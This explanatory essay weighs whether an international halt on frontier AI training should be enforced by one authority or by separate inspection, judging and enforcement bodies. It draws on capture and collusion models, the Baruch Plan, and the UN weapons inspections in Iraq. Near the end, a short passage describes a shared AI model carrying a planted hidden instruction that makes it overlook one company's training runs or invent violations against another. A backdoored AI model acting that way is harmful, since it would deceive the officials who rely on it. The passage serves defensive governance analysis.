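A simplified version with invented figures shows the mechanism. A government can raise at most $100 million a year, and public services cost $40 million. Politicians value a dollar next year at 80 cents today, so an income of $20 million a year for as long as they hold office is worth $100 million to them now.

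Suppose first that one politician controls everything. He could take the whole $100 million this year and lose his job. To prevent this, voters have to let him take $20 million a year, because with any less he would do better by taking everything at once.

If a president and a legislature can each draw on the treasury without the other's consent, either can take whatever the other leaves. Voters must then let each take about $16.7 million a year, or $33 million altogether, which leaves them worse off than with one politician. This is because each body has less income to lose by misbehaving, while a lot of money is still within reach. *Separation of Powers and Accountability* (1996), an earlier version of the work, called this a "common pool" problem.

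The result changes if each body needs the other. Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2011), in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?*, describe the solution as separating decisions about taxes from decisions about spending. In the simplified version it works like this:

1. The president proposes how much money to raise.
2. The legislature proposes how to divide it.
3. Nobody can spend anything unless both agree.
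4. Voters look at their taxes and services, then keep or dismiss each body separately.

The legislature will keep whatever the services don't need, so a president who raised extra money would get none of it and would lose votes for high taxes. He therefore raises only $50 million. Services take $40 million of that, and the legislature keeps $10 million. The legislature could take all $50 million once and lose office, but keeping $10 million a year is worth just as much to it. The voters now lose $10 million a year, half of what they lost to the single politician.

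This protects voters only if the two bodies want different things. If they could trust each other to raise the full $100 million and split it, with $60 million for the legislature and $40 million for the president, both would gain and voters would have no protection. The 1996 version therefore warns that the rules for appointing governments must prevent collusion.

The US–China draft has both weaknesses. Any member may take a Protective Action alone, which creates a common-pool problem. A state that bombs a rival's data centre benefits from weakening that rival, while every member shares the risk of war. Inspections need the consent of two powers that are supposed to be rivals but could both want a secret AI project. If they secretly agreed to ignore each other's hidden clusters, they could end the halt without breaking any of the treaty's voting rules.

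The model covers only politicians who do harm by acting, so requiring joint consent restrains them. But an institution maintaining a halt can do just as much harm by failing to act, for instance by refusing to find an ally guilty, and then a consent rule helps the wrongdoer. It therefore makes sense to require joint consent for exemptions and for force, but to let one body open an inspection on its own.

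### Would competition do better?

In *A Revisionist View of the Separation of Powers* (1994), the economists Geoffrey Brennan and Alan Hamlin argue that dividing functions can leave citizens worse off than a single authority would. As a remedy, they propose competition between institutions that can do the same job.

Tolls show why this can happen. Suppose that 120 lorries a day would use a free road, and that every dollar of toll drives one of them away. A single owner makes the most money by charging $60, and 60 lorries pay. If two owners each control half the road's length, each does best by charging $40. The trip now costs $80 and only 40 lorries make it, because neither owner cares about the traffic the other loses. Two rival roads between the same towns would bring the price down.

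When a medical institute needs permits from three separate agencies, each agency can add its own forms and delays without bearing the loss if the research never happens. This is a drawback of divided authority, and a good reason to let a single agency approve small, harmless projects.

But competition between agencies that license dangerous training runs would undermine a halt. Companies would apply to the most lenient agency, so any agency that wanted applicants would have a reason to be lenient. Brennan and Hamlin's argument is strongest where the public wants more of whatever the institutions supply. A halt is meant to reduce the number of large training runs, so a high "toll" on them is no objection.

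*Unified versus Divided Political Authority* (Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita, 2017) uses a model of elections to analyse another advantage of separate offices. Voters who give two jobs to one official learn more about that person, because they see two sets of results, but they must then keep or dismiss the official for both. With separate offices, they can keep a good inspector and dismiss a bad prosecutor. In the model, a single official works harder overall but divides the effort between the jobs in a way that matches the voters' priorities less well. Separate offices are better if candidates differ enormously in ability, as the first people to run a halt may well do, since nobody has ever done these jobs. Alexander Hamilton preferred a single executive because he thought the public could watch one person more easily than several.

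### Parties and blocs

Madison assumed that politicians would be loyal to their institutions. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, two American law professors, argue in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that politicians are mostly loyal to their parties. A senator whose party holds the presidency has little to gain from defending the Senate against the president. Checks between Congress and the president therefore work quite differently when one party controls both.

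Party loyalty does not always decide how officials act. In 1974 the US Supreme Court ruled 8–0 that President Nixon had to hand over the Watergate tapes, even though he had appointed three of the eight justices. Those three had life tenure, so they no longer needed the party's support. Forteza and Pereyra, in *Separation of Powers with Ideological Parties*, also find that checks and balances can still help voters when politicians belong to ideological parties. The benefit is clear in their model when politics is highly polarised and uncompetitive, though they acknowledge the common worry that polarisation combined with too many checks leads to inaction.

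The objection is more serious for a halt, because most international officials eventually return to their own countries. A monitoring agency with a Dutch director, a tribunal with a Japanese president and an enforcement council with an American chair could have separate offices, budgets and legal mandates. A Chinese diplomat would still see three officials from allied countries, and would probably treat them as a single authority. Appointing a Chinese tribunal president would give the three bodies conflicting interests, but the conflict would be between governments, and one side would control the tribunal.

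Levinson and Pildes suggest giving some powers of oversight to the opposition party. Germany does something similar by letting a quarter of the members of its parliament force a committee of inquiry, even if the governing majority objects. A halt treaty could let any quarter of its member countries order an inspection, whichever bloc they belonged to. This seems much better than writing today's alliances into the treaty, because a halt might last for decades and the blocs could change. It would also give countries outside both blocs some influence, since each side would want their votes.

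### No common voters, and a much stronger enforcer

Constitutional theory assumes a state that can make its own institutions obey. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes applying the separation of powers to AI, and says explicitly that checks and balances presuppose a structure able to distribute power. The proposal is written with liberal democracies in mind, but a halt would have to work between such democracies and China.

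It would also have to work without common voters, whereas all the models above rely on someone who can dismiss the people in charge. Stephenson and Nzelibe (2008), in *Political Accountability Under Alternative Institutional Regimes*, show how much the power to dismiss matters. In their model, a president is considering a military intervention that voters would want only if its chance of success were above 50 per cent. The voters cannot see the odds, and the president may be a hawk who would go ahead at, say, 30 per cent.

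If the president decides alone, voters can restrain hawkish presidents only by punishing failure very harshly, which also deters some interventions the voters would have wanted. If a legislature must agree, it screens out some bad interventions, so voters can relax the punishment. These two effects cancel out in the model, so the legislature's veto doesn't change how often the country intervenes. Voters do best if the president may either ask the legislature or act without it, because they can see when a president acts alone and can reward and punish that president differently.

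The right to take Protective Actions looks a lot like this third system, since a member can wait for the Council or openly attack on its own. But American voters would judge an American president who ordered a strike on a Chinese laboratory, and they might not mind if it was unjustified. The people living next to the laboratory would have no vote. Other governments could sanction the United States, but few would want to.

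The enforcer may also be far stronger than the judge. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The United States rejected the judgment. Nicaragua went to the Security Council, which is responsible for enforcing the court's rulings. Eleven of the council's fifteen members voted for a resolution calling on the United States to comply, but the United States vetoed it. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but that rule did not prevent the veto.

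A separate judge has more power over an enforcer that needs help from others. The United States cannot control the supply of advanced chips without Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. If the Netherlands had promised to suspend exports to any member that defied the tribunal, an American president would have a practical reason to obey. Madison would have recognised that promise as a means of self-defence for the tribunal. But it would not restrain a dominant AI project that could make its own chips and defeat any army, so a tribunal could do little more than publish opinions against such a project.

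### Keeping investigators and judges apart inside one agency

Setting up three institutions takes time, which governments might not have if they impose a halt in an emergency. A faster option is to create one agency in which different staff monitor, judge and enforce. American regulators have worked this way for decades.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an official who investigates or prosecutes a case may not help to decide it, or a related one. The administrative law judge who hears the evidence may not work under the investigators. Agencies cannot rate these judges' performance, and can dismiss them only for good cause. But the separation does not cover the commissioners who run an agency, who may vote to bring a case and later hear the appeal. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a body that both investigates and judges is not automatically unfair.

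The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, shows how separating enforcement from judging inside one agency can fail. In 2022 it admitted that its enforcement staff had been able to open confidential memos written for the commissioners deciding their cases. It said this had not affected any decision, but in 2023 it dropped 42 pending cases. The agency still had a rule against mixing the two jobs but had failed to control access to its files.

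The cases in which staff had opened these memos included that of George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager whom the SEC had fined $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that a person the SEC seeks to fine for fraud has a right to a jury trial in an ordinary court. Justice Neil Gorsuch, agreeing with the majority, cited a report that the SEC won about 90 per cent of contested cases before its own judges and 69 per cent in court. That gap is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because the SEC chose which cases went to its own judges and which went to court. The law professor Urska Velikonja examined the record in 2017 and found no robust link between the type of court and the result.

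Appeals courts disagreed in 2025 about how broadly *Jarkesy* applies. One threw out a $57 million fine that the Federal Communications Commission had imposed on AT&T for mishandling customers' location data. Another upheld a fine of about $47 million on Verizon for similar conduct, reasoning that Verizon could have refused to pay and had a jury trial when the government sued for the money. The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to hear both cases. The judges' layers of protection from dismissal are also less secure. The Justice Department announced in February 2025 that it considered them unconstitutional and would stop defending them.

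*Jarkesy* concerned fines, which American law has traditionally left to courts and juries. The ruling does not require a jury for an order to stop doing something, so an American agency maintaining a halt could probably order a company to switch off its chips within hours and go to court later if it wanted to fine the company. This division would suit a halt anyway, because only the shutdown is urgent.

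An international agency could easily copy the internal rules by giving its judges single fixed terms, keeping them out of investigations and storing their papers where inspectors could not open them. It would still have the problem at the top, because the governments on its council would oversee both the investigators and the judges. An American company can take the SEC to a federal court that the SEC does not control. The founders of an international agency would have to create such a court, or persuade states to accept the rulings of an existing one.

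## What is the case for a single authority?

Alexander Hamilton accepted the separation of powers but wanted the executive branch to have one head. In *Federalist 70* (1788), he listed unity first among the four ingredients of an energetic executive. He argued that one person can generally act with more "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch" than a group. He accepted slow legislatures because he thought debate improved laws, but he believed that disagreement among the people carrying out a law did only harm. Two executives of equal rank could block each other in an emergency, and the public might split into factions behind them.

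Hamilton's most serious objection to having several people in charge was that it "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". His example was New York, where the governor and a council shared the power to appoint officials. When they appointed somebody scandalously bad, they blamed each other, and the public could not tell who was responsible.

The same thing could easily happen under a halt. Suppose the operators of the undeclared cluster finish training a forbidden model. The monitoring agency says it sent a warning, the tribunal says the evidence was too thin, and the enforcement council says it was waiting for a ruling. All three may be telling the truth. If one institution had done all three jobs, its director could not have blamed the failure on another body.

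### Time, secrets and gaps

The most obvious advantage of a single authority is speed. Under the US–China draft treaty, the undeclared cluster could run for six days before inspectors arrived. A single authority that could send its own inspectors within a day would reach the cluster before it passed the limit for further training of a finished model, and the authority's director could switch off the chips immediately.

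Dividing authority also requires institutions to pass evidence to one another. Inspectors must persuade judges who have not visited the data centre, and the judges must then persuade enforcers, often with the most sensitive details removed. Suppose that inspectors, judges and enforcers each do their own job correctly 95 per cent of the time. If all three work in one institution and share evidence perfectly, they stop about 86 per cent of violations. If the evidence has to pass between institutions twice, and each transfer succeeds 95 per cent of the time, they stop only about 77 per cent.

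Those figures are invented, but they show why small losses matter when a single missed violation may be irreversible. If five groups try to break the halt over the years, the single authority has a 46 per cent chance of stopping all of them, compared with 28 per cent for the divided one. The comparison assumes that judges inside a single authority are as good as independent ones, and the SEC's record gives some reason to doubt that.

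A single authority can also keep secrets more easily. An intelligence service that has obtained shipping records might show them to one cleared official but refuse if an inspectorate, a tribunal and an enforcement council would all read them.

Separate mandates also leave gaps. If one agency registers clusters larger than 16 H100s and another polices banned research, a company could buy dozens of smaller clusters and use them to test more efficient training methods. The first agency would ignore the clusters because they are too small, and the second would never hear about the purchases. One institution with both jobs would have a better chance of noticing the research, though only if its departments share information.

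Hamilton's argument was about the executive, and in a later essay he defended independent judges. His reasoning therefore supports combining monitoring with enforcement much more clearly than it supports letting those who monitor or enforce also decide who is guilty.

### An authority that would own the dangerous work

In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, five American consultants designed the most ambitious single authority anyone has proposed for a dangerous technology. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, led the group, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Historians usually call *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson of the State Department, who led the committee the group reported to.

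The consultants started with inspection but soon gave up on it as the main safeguard. Making fuel for a power station takes mostly the same steps as making it for a bomb, so inspectors would have to work out what each operator intended. A single enrichment plant in national hands might need 300 inspectors. Talented scientists would not want a career of auditing and policing, and without them an agency would fall behind. Barnard and colleagues argued that its inspectors could not then look intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

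The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that made bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do safer work, such as operating small research reactors, under licence. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the rules, whatever they planned to do with the ore. They expected much of the remaining inspection to happen during other work, because an engineer visiting to advise on a reactor would also see how its owners were using it.

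Banning private ownership of large clusters is a good idea for any regulator that struggles to prove intent. The US–China draft treaty uses a weak version of this by making undeclared clusters illegal. But states and companies would still own the declared ones, so inspectors would have to keep checking what those chips were doing. If an international authority owned every large cluster and rented out computing time, a privately run cluster of 2,000 H100s would be a violation however the host state explained it, even if it really did medical research.

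It would also be a far bigger takeover than the one the consultants proposed. Atomic power was not yet an industry in 1946, whereas more than a billion people now use AI. The consultants hoped to leave about half of atomic power in national or private hands by "denaturing" the fuel, or mixing in material that makes it hard to use in a bomb. But within three months, the American delegate to the UN was warning that the public had overestimated denaturing. Nobody has a reliable way to modify an AI chip so that it can run a hospital's software but cannot help train a forbidden model.

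The argument about expertise is harder to apply to AI. Barnard and colleagues wanted the authority to lead the world in weapons research so that it would recognise new dangers first. An authority that built the most advanced AI for the same reason might create the superintelligence that the halt was meant to prevent. It could instead study training methods on models well below the limit, but it would know less about what someone breaking the halt with a larger cluster could achieve.

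The Atomic Development Authority was also not a complete single authority. If it suspected a site that it had no right to enter, it would take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the host country to grant access. The Security Council or another UN body would oversee it, much as congressional committees oversee American agencies. It would have no serious army. The consultants planned to spread its plants around the world so that if one country seized the plants on its territory, other countries could seize the plants on theirs and would have time to respond.

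That balance depended on bombs being slow to make. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, estimated that a country might need twelve months to produce a bomb after seizing a plant, or less if it had prepared in secret. A government that seized a data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in under six hours. An AI version of this design would have to make the chips useless to whoever seized them, for example with off-switches in several countries.

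### Punishment without a veto

Baruch presented the American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) kept most of the authority the consultants had proposed and added penalties, which the treaty would fix in advance. They would cover five offences, including possessing a bomb illegally, seizing one of the authority's plants and deliberately interfering with the authority's work. Individuals could be liable too, as at the Nuremberg trials.

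Each of the five great powers could veto sanctions in the Security Council, but Baruch said that no veto should protect a country that broke its promise not to develop atomic weapons. He argued that the time between the violation and the disaster would be too short for a long debate, and people now give the same reason for responding quickly to a forbidden training run.

Abolishing the veto would have removed a legal obstacle to punishing the Soviet Union, but still no one could have done so without a war. A press account from the period in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* describes a later version of the plan, under which the authority would report serious violations to governments and the UN, and a grave one might give countries the right to defend themselves. Enforcement would still have ultimately depended on national armies. Acheson later wrote that the promise of swift punishment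 added nothing to the treaty and made a Soviet refusal almost certain.

### What the Soviet Union objected to

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days after Baruch with a draft treaty that banned the production and use of atomic weapons. Countries would destroy their existing bombs within three months, according to Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021). Each government would punish violators within its own borders. In July, Gromyko told a private meeting that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. Any permanent member could have vetoed those sanctions.

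The Soviet Union then became more open to inspection. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020), the historian David Holloway describes this change using cables from Stalin's archive. In October 1946, a Soviet scientific adviser warned that his government looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. In November, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system.

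By February 1947 Gromyko had gone further. According to the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records, 106th Meeting* (1947), he accepted that the inspecting body could make some decisions by majority vote. Only sanctions required the agreement of all five great powers. In terms of a modern AI halt, the Soviet Union was offering to give up its veto over some monitoring decisions but keep it over enforcement.

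Ten of the Commission's twelve members had already voted for Baruch's proposals at the end of December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council.

Most of the Soviet objections were about matters other than having a single authority, so they don't show that the great powers would refuse one. Gromyko's main complaint was about the order of disarmament. The United States would keep its bombs until the control system worked, while other countries opened their mines and gave up their own chance to build a bomb. The Soviet Union would have objected just as much to three separate agencies with the same timetable. A halt on AI development raises the same problem if one country has to stop training before the other, or if a dominant AI project keeps its best models while everyone else gives theirs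 up.

Another objection was that the West would win the votes. Nuremberg.media, whose account is sympathetic to the Soviet side, points out that the authority would have decided by majority vote when the United States could count on having the majority. The ten votes in December suggest the worry was reasonable. Dividing the authority would not have helped if the same ten countries had appointed the head of every agency.

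The dispute over the veto was about enforcement. Gromyko complained that abolishing it meant assuming from the start that the great powers might be the violators. That assumption seems fair, because they were the countries most able to build a bomb. It would be just as fair to assume that the United States and China are the most likely to break a halt on AI development.

Gromyko objected to the single authority itself in March 1947. According to a newspaper report, *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, he argued that unlimited control by an international body would mean unlimited interference in a country's internal affairs. This is a serious objection to an authority that owns mines and factories, and to one that would own data centres. A narrower inspectorate would have partly answered it.

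Perhaps no design for international control of the bomb would have worked. In August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build his own, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. The failure of the Baruch Plan is therefore weak evidence against a single authority, and better evidence that a country behind in a race will refuse to stop while the leader keeps its advantage.

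### Weapons inspectors in Iraq

The UN Special Commission, or UNSCOM, had much more power over Iraq than any inspectorate is likely to have over the United States or China. The Security Council created it in 1991, after a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. UNSCOM had to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles, while the International Atomic Energy Agency handled the nuclear programme. Iraq could not sell its oil freely until the Council was satisfied.

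UNSCOM was a monitor with very close ties to the enforcing powers. Governments lent it most of its experts and paid their salaries. The United States lent it a U-2 spy plane, and several intelligence services told it where to look. When Iraq blocked inspectors, the Security Council could threaten consequences, and American aircraft in the region could carry out the threat.

This arrangement achieved a great deal. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical weapons agents. Iraq denied for four years that it had made biological weapons. Inspectors then found that it had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use, and in 1995 Iraq admitted making anthrax and botulinum toxin. One of the factories, al-Hakam, had supposedly produced animal feed, and UNSCOM had it demolished in 1996.

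UNSCOM's ties to the enforcing powers also helped destroy it. In early 1999 *The Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the inspectors' monitoring system, without UNSCOM's leaders knowing, and used it to listen to the Iraqi military. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and it now had a good argument for keeping them out. The United States had also weakened Iraq's reason to cooperate in 1997, when Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said she did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons.

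In December 1998 the chairman of UNSCOM, the UN commission inspecting Iraq's weapons programs, reported that Iraq was not cooperating. The inspectors left, and the United States and Britain began four days of bombing while the Security Council was still discussing the report. Iraq refused to let inspectors back for almost four years. The United States and Britain had acted quickly, as supporters of a single authority would want, but they lost their best source of evidence as a result.

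The Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with a new commission, UNMOVIC. Its inspectors were UN employees, and Iraqi oil revenue paid their salaries. Hans Blix, who led it, was willing to receive intelligence from governments but insisted that UNMOVIC should not give them any in return. UNMOVIC entered Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections. It found some missiles that exceeded the permitted range but no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 anyway. Their own search team later found no such stockpiles either and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

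UNMOVIC's independence made its findings more trustworthy, but UNMOVIC could not make the enforcers wait for them. A single authority with its own means of enforcement might have done better, because the people deciding whether to use force would also have been responsible for the inspections. But they would have been under pressure to find evidence for whatever they had already decided to do.

### Centralised and fragmented governance

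Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked at trade, environmental and security agreements to find out when a single global organisation works better than several in the same field. That is a slightly different question from whether one body should monitor, judge and enforce, and they were writing about AI governance in general. Their considerations are still useful, but some change a lot when applied to a halt.

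One argument for a single authority is that a politically powerful central body can prevent other bodies' rules from conflicting with its own. The World Trade Organization is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Environmental agreements have no such central body. The treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged the use of chemicals called HFCs for decades, although they are powerful greenhouse gases. Similarly, a health agency that subsidised ever larger medical models could undermine a halt on AI development if nobody had the authority to overrule it.

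A single authority also saves money and makes it easier for poorer countries to take part, since they do not have to send delegates to several bodies. The cost of a few extra secretariats is trivial compared with the harm a halt is meant to prevent, so the shortage of qualified engineers is a stronger reason to have one authority. Very few can read a training log well enough to spot a forbidden run, and three institutions competing for them might each end up with too few.

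Cihon and colleagues list slowness as a drawback of centralisation. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. But their trade examples suggest that the number of countries may matter more than the number of institutions. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in eight months, while the 125 countries in the round of talks that began in 1986 needed 91 months. A single authority with two founding members could probably start work sooner than three agencies with a hundred members.

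Splitting the power to enforce a halt among several institutions can make the halt more brittle when each institution has a different function. A tribunal has no cases to judge without inspectors, and inspectors can report violations but not stop them without an enforcer. Cihon and colleagues argue that a central institution is more brittle because a fragmented system fails completely only if all its parts fail at once. That is true when the parts can replace each other, but these cannot. A single authority does have a different weakness, because lobbyists or a hostile government have only one institution to win over.

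International agreements also tend to give up strict rules to gain wide membership. The negotiators of the Paris Agreement on climate weakened its legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. A halt needs both strict rules and the major powers, because weak rules would permit dangerous training, and strict rules without China or the United States would leave that country free to continue. Its best chance is probably strict rules among the few countries that control the chip supply, which could then refuse chips to any country that stayed out.

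With several institutions, governments can also "forum shop", taking an issue to whichever body suits them. This sometimes helps. Campaigners stuck in one set of talks on landmines moved to another and got a ban. But a state accused of breaking a halt would use the same freedom to look for the most lenient body, and it might need only a two-week delay.

Cihon and colleagues are least certain about coordination. Separate institutions sometimes organise themselves without a central body, and they can try different policies and learn from each other. Trade agreements came together this way to form the World Trade Organization, but it took decades. Trial and error works well when the errors are survivable, as they would be if countries tried different ways of licensing small training runs. But if a country's policy failed to stop someone from building a superintelligence, it would have little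 chance to learn from the mistake.

*Fragmentation and the Future*, a later version of the work, applies the same trade-offs to AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It keeps the warning that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation if governments cannot change it. Cihon and colleagues suggest periodic renegotiation and expiry clauses. For a halt, it would be safer if only the authority's mandate expired. The prohibition would stay in force, and another body would be ready to take over inspections the same day. Otherwise, governments that wanted to get rid of a bad inspectorate would have to risk ending the halt too.

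## Are divided institutions harder to capture?

Splitting a single authority into three bodies makes capture harder for someone who wants to misuse the power to enforce a halt, but easier for someone who wants to block its use.

A government might try to misuse the power by having enforcers close a rival's honest laboratory. A company with a secret training run only needs to keep the enforcers away. Suppose that to shut down a cluster, an inspectorate must report a violation, a tribunal must confirm it, and an enforcer must switch off the chips. Suppose also that an attempt to capture any one of these three bodies has a 10 per cent chance of success, regardless of what happens with the others.

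Suppose three bodies must all agree to enforce a halt, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of being captured. Misusing the power requires capturing all three, which has a chance of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. Blocking its use requires capturing at least one, which has a chance of 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), or 27.1 per cent. With a single authority, both chances are 10 per cent.

Let *W* again be the harm from acting wrongly and *M* the harm from missing a real violation. If attempts at misuse and attempts at blocking are equally common, the expected harm is 0.1*W* + 0.1*M* with a single authority and 0.001*W* + 0.271*M* with three bodies. Dividing the power does less expected harm only if *W* is more than about 1.7 times *M*. So people who fear a secret superintelligence more than a wrongful shutdown should want one body to control shutdowns. Requiring three consents makes more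 sense for an air strike on a nuclear-armed country, because *W* is far larger.

The odds reverse if the chips stay off until all three bodies approve a training run. A company that wants to do forbidden training must then capture all three, which has a 0.1 per cent chance, while a rival that wants to obstruct honest research needs to capture only one. The US–China draft treaty works this way for mid-sized runs, which need signatures from two inspectors. But the owner of an undeclared cluster could train without seeking approval. Preventing that would require chips that stop working without a regular code from each body, and locks that a government's engineers couldn't break.

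Aubert and Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation in developing countries*, apply the same arithmetic to honest mistakes. If two reviewers must both approve a project, and each wrongly approves 10 per cent of bad ones, only 1 per cent of bad projects get through. If each also wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good projects, 19 per cent are rejected overall. Requiring both approvals therefore suits decisions where bad projects are common and approving one does great harm. A licence for a very large training run fits that description much better than a licence for a hospital's diagnostic model.

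### Shared weaknesses

The 0.1 per cent figure depends on the three bodies being independent. If half of each body's 10 per cent risk came from something that would capture all three at once, the chance of misuse would rise from 0.1 to 5 per cent.

| Arrangement | Chance of misuse | Chance of blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Single authority | 10% | 10% |
| Three bodies, independent risks | 0.1% | 27.1% |
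| Three bodies, half of each one's risk shared | 5.0% | 19.2% |
| Three bodies, all risk shared | 10% | 10% |

If half the risk is shared, dividing authority still halves the chance of misuse but nearly doubles the chance of blocking, which is a much worse trade-off than if the risks were independent.

Several institutions can be captured at once if they share a funder. In 2002 the United States wanted to remove José Bustani, the head of the international agency that inspects chemical weapons. It paid 22 per cent of the agency's budget and made clear that it might withhold the money. Forty-eight member states voted to dismiss Bustani, seven voted against and 43 abstained, although the members had unanimously reappointed him two years earlier. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. If the United States had also been paying a fifth of the budgets of a separate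 tribunal and a separate enforcement agency, it could have used the same threat against all three.

A dominant state can also offer the directors good jobs at home when their terms end, or supply most of the intelligence that all three bodies rely on. If it gives them doctored satellite images, all three will probably reach the same wrong conclusion, even if every official is honest.

Sharing an AI system could be worse. Suppose inspectors use an AI model to read training logs, judges use it to summarise the evidence, and enforcers use it to draft shutdown orders. Someone who had planted a hidden instruction in the model could make it overlook one company's training runs, or invent violations by another and confirm them at each stage. The model's developer might well be one of the companies under inspection. Each body could buy its AI from a different developer, but few companies make models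 good enough for this work, and all of them might want the halt to end.

### Regulators who each know half

Economists usually model capture as a secret deal. A regulator discovers something that would cost a company money, and the company pays for silence. The government can prevent the deal by rewarding the regulator for reporting, but the reward has to be worth more than the bribe. One way to compare institutions is therefore by how large a reward each one needs.

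*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that splitting tasks and information between regulators can make the necessary reward smaller. In a simplified example with invented figures, a company is hiding some chips and some forbidden research. Silence about the chips is worth $10 million to the company if the research stays secret, but only $2 million if the research comes out, because the company is then in trouble anyway.

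An inspectorate that knows about both the chips and the research can tell which case applies and ask for up to $10 million, so the government must offer a reward of about $10 million to keep it honest. A separate chip inspectorate doesn't know what the research inspectorate has found. If it asks for $10 million, the company may refuse, and a failed request for a bribe is dangerous, so it is safer to ask for the $2 million that the company would pay in either case. A reward slightly above $2 million then keeps the chip inspectorate honest.

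The result depends on regulators playing safe in this way. An inspector who gambled on the full $10 million would need a larger reward. But Aubert and Laffont point out that separation also has a cumulative benefit, because whenever one regulator reports honestly, the company has less to gain by bribing the other.

They also say the major weakness of such arguments is the assumption that the separate regulators won't collude. If the regulators collude perfectly, the government in effect has one regulator. Collusion is harder when neither knows exactly what the other has to sell, so the government should keep their files apart. In a halt, however, separate files would make it harder to piece together a violation from chip records and research records. Having both inspectorates report to the tribunal, and not to each other, would avoid most of this problem.

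Aubert and Laffont warn against having regulators supervise each other, because it makes collusion easy. If American inspectors checked Chinese clusters and Chinese inspectors checked American ones, each side could offer to keep quiet about the other's violations in return for the same treatment. An auditor would find no payments, because none would be needed.

### Inspectors before an accident and investigators after it

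Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, study a different division, in which separate monitors do similar work at different times. In their model:

1. A company decides whether to take costly precautions, which nobody else can see directly.
2. A monitor may inspect before any accident. If it discovers that the company took no precautions, the company loses the reward it would have received for operating without an accident.
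3. If an accident happens and nobody yet knows whether the company was careless, a monitor may investigate. An investigator from a separate body may also discover any bribe the company is paying to the inspector.

A careless company has a good reason to bribe the inspector. Hiriart and colleagues assume that large bribes are disproportionately hard to pay. If hiding a bribe of *b* costs *b* squared, one bribe of 10 costs 100 to hide, while two bribes of 5 cost 50 in total. The company therefore wants to spread its bribes as thinly as it can.

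If one agency does both jobs, the company can promise it the same bribe in three outcomes: no accident happens, an accident happens but the investigation finds nothing, or the investigation finds the carelessness and the agency keeps quiet. If a separate and honest body investigates, the company can pay only in the first two outcomes, because the investigator would expose the bribe in the third. To keep the expected payment the same, the company must make each bribe larger, which wastes more of the money.

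The size of the reward for honesty follows from this. Let *S* be the expected value of silence to the company, and *k*(*b*) what the inspector actually enjoys from a bribe of *b* after the costs of hiding it. As *b* grows, *k*(*b*) rises more and more slowly. Let *α* be the probability that no later investigation succeeds. The government prevents bribery if the inspector's reward, *V*, satisfies

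*V* ≥ *k*(*S*) with one agency, and

*V* ≥ *α* × *k*(*S*/*α*) with separate ones.

Suppose silence is worth $8 million, *α* is 0.8, and hiding a bribe of *b* million dollars wastes 0.04*b*² million. With one agency, the company can pay $8 million in every outcome. The agency keeps $5.44 million of that, so the reward must be at least as large. With separate agencies, the company can pay $10 million, but only 80 per cent of the time. The inspector keeps $6 million when the bribe is paid, or $4.8 million on average, so a reward of that size is enough.

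Hiriart and colleagues prove that separation does better no matter how often the two monitors act, as long as both sometimes do. In their model, the investigator can't punish the company further, because the accident has already cost it everything a court could take. Investigating accidents is therefore worth the money only because it makes the inspectors harder to bribe.

The benefit disappears if the cost of hiding a bribe is proportional to its size. With *k*(*b*) = 0.6*b*, for example, both arrangements need a reward of $4.8 million. The proof also assumes that the monitors don't collude with each other and that each expects the other to be honest. If the company can plan to bribe both monitors, as in Hiriart and colleagues' analysis, the investigator needs a reward too, and separation is better only if early inspections are frequent enough.

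Hiriart and colleagues mention two real cases. Canada's Department of Transport used to set aviation safety standards, run airports and air traffic control, license airlines and investigate crashes, so it often investigated a system it ran itself. The government eventually gave crash investigations to an independent board. The US Department of Energy did the reverse with its nuclear sites, merging the office that wrote safety guidance with the one that checked safety. Hiriart and colleagues doubt the merger was wise.

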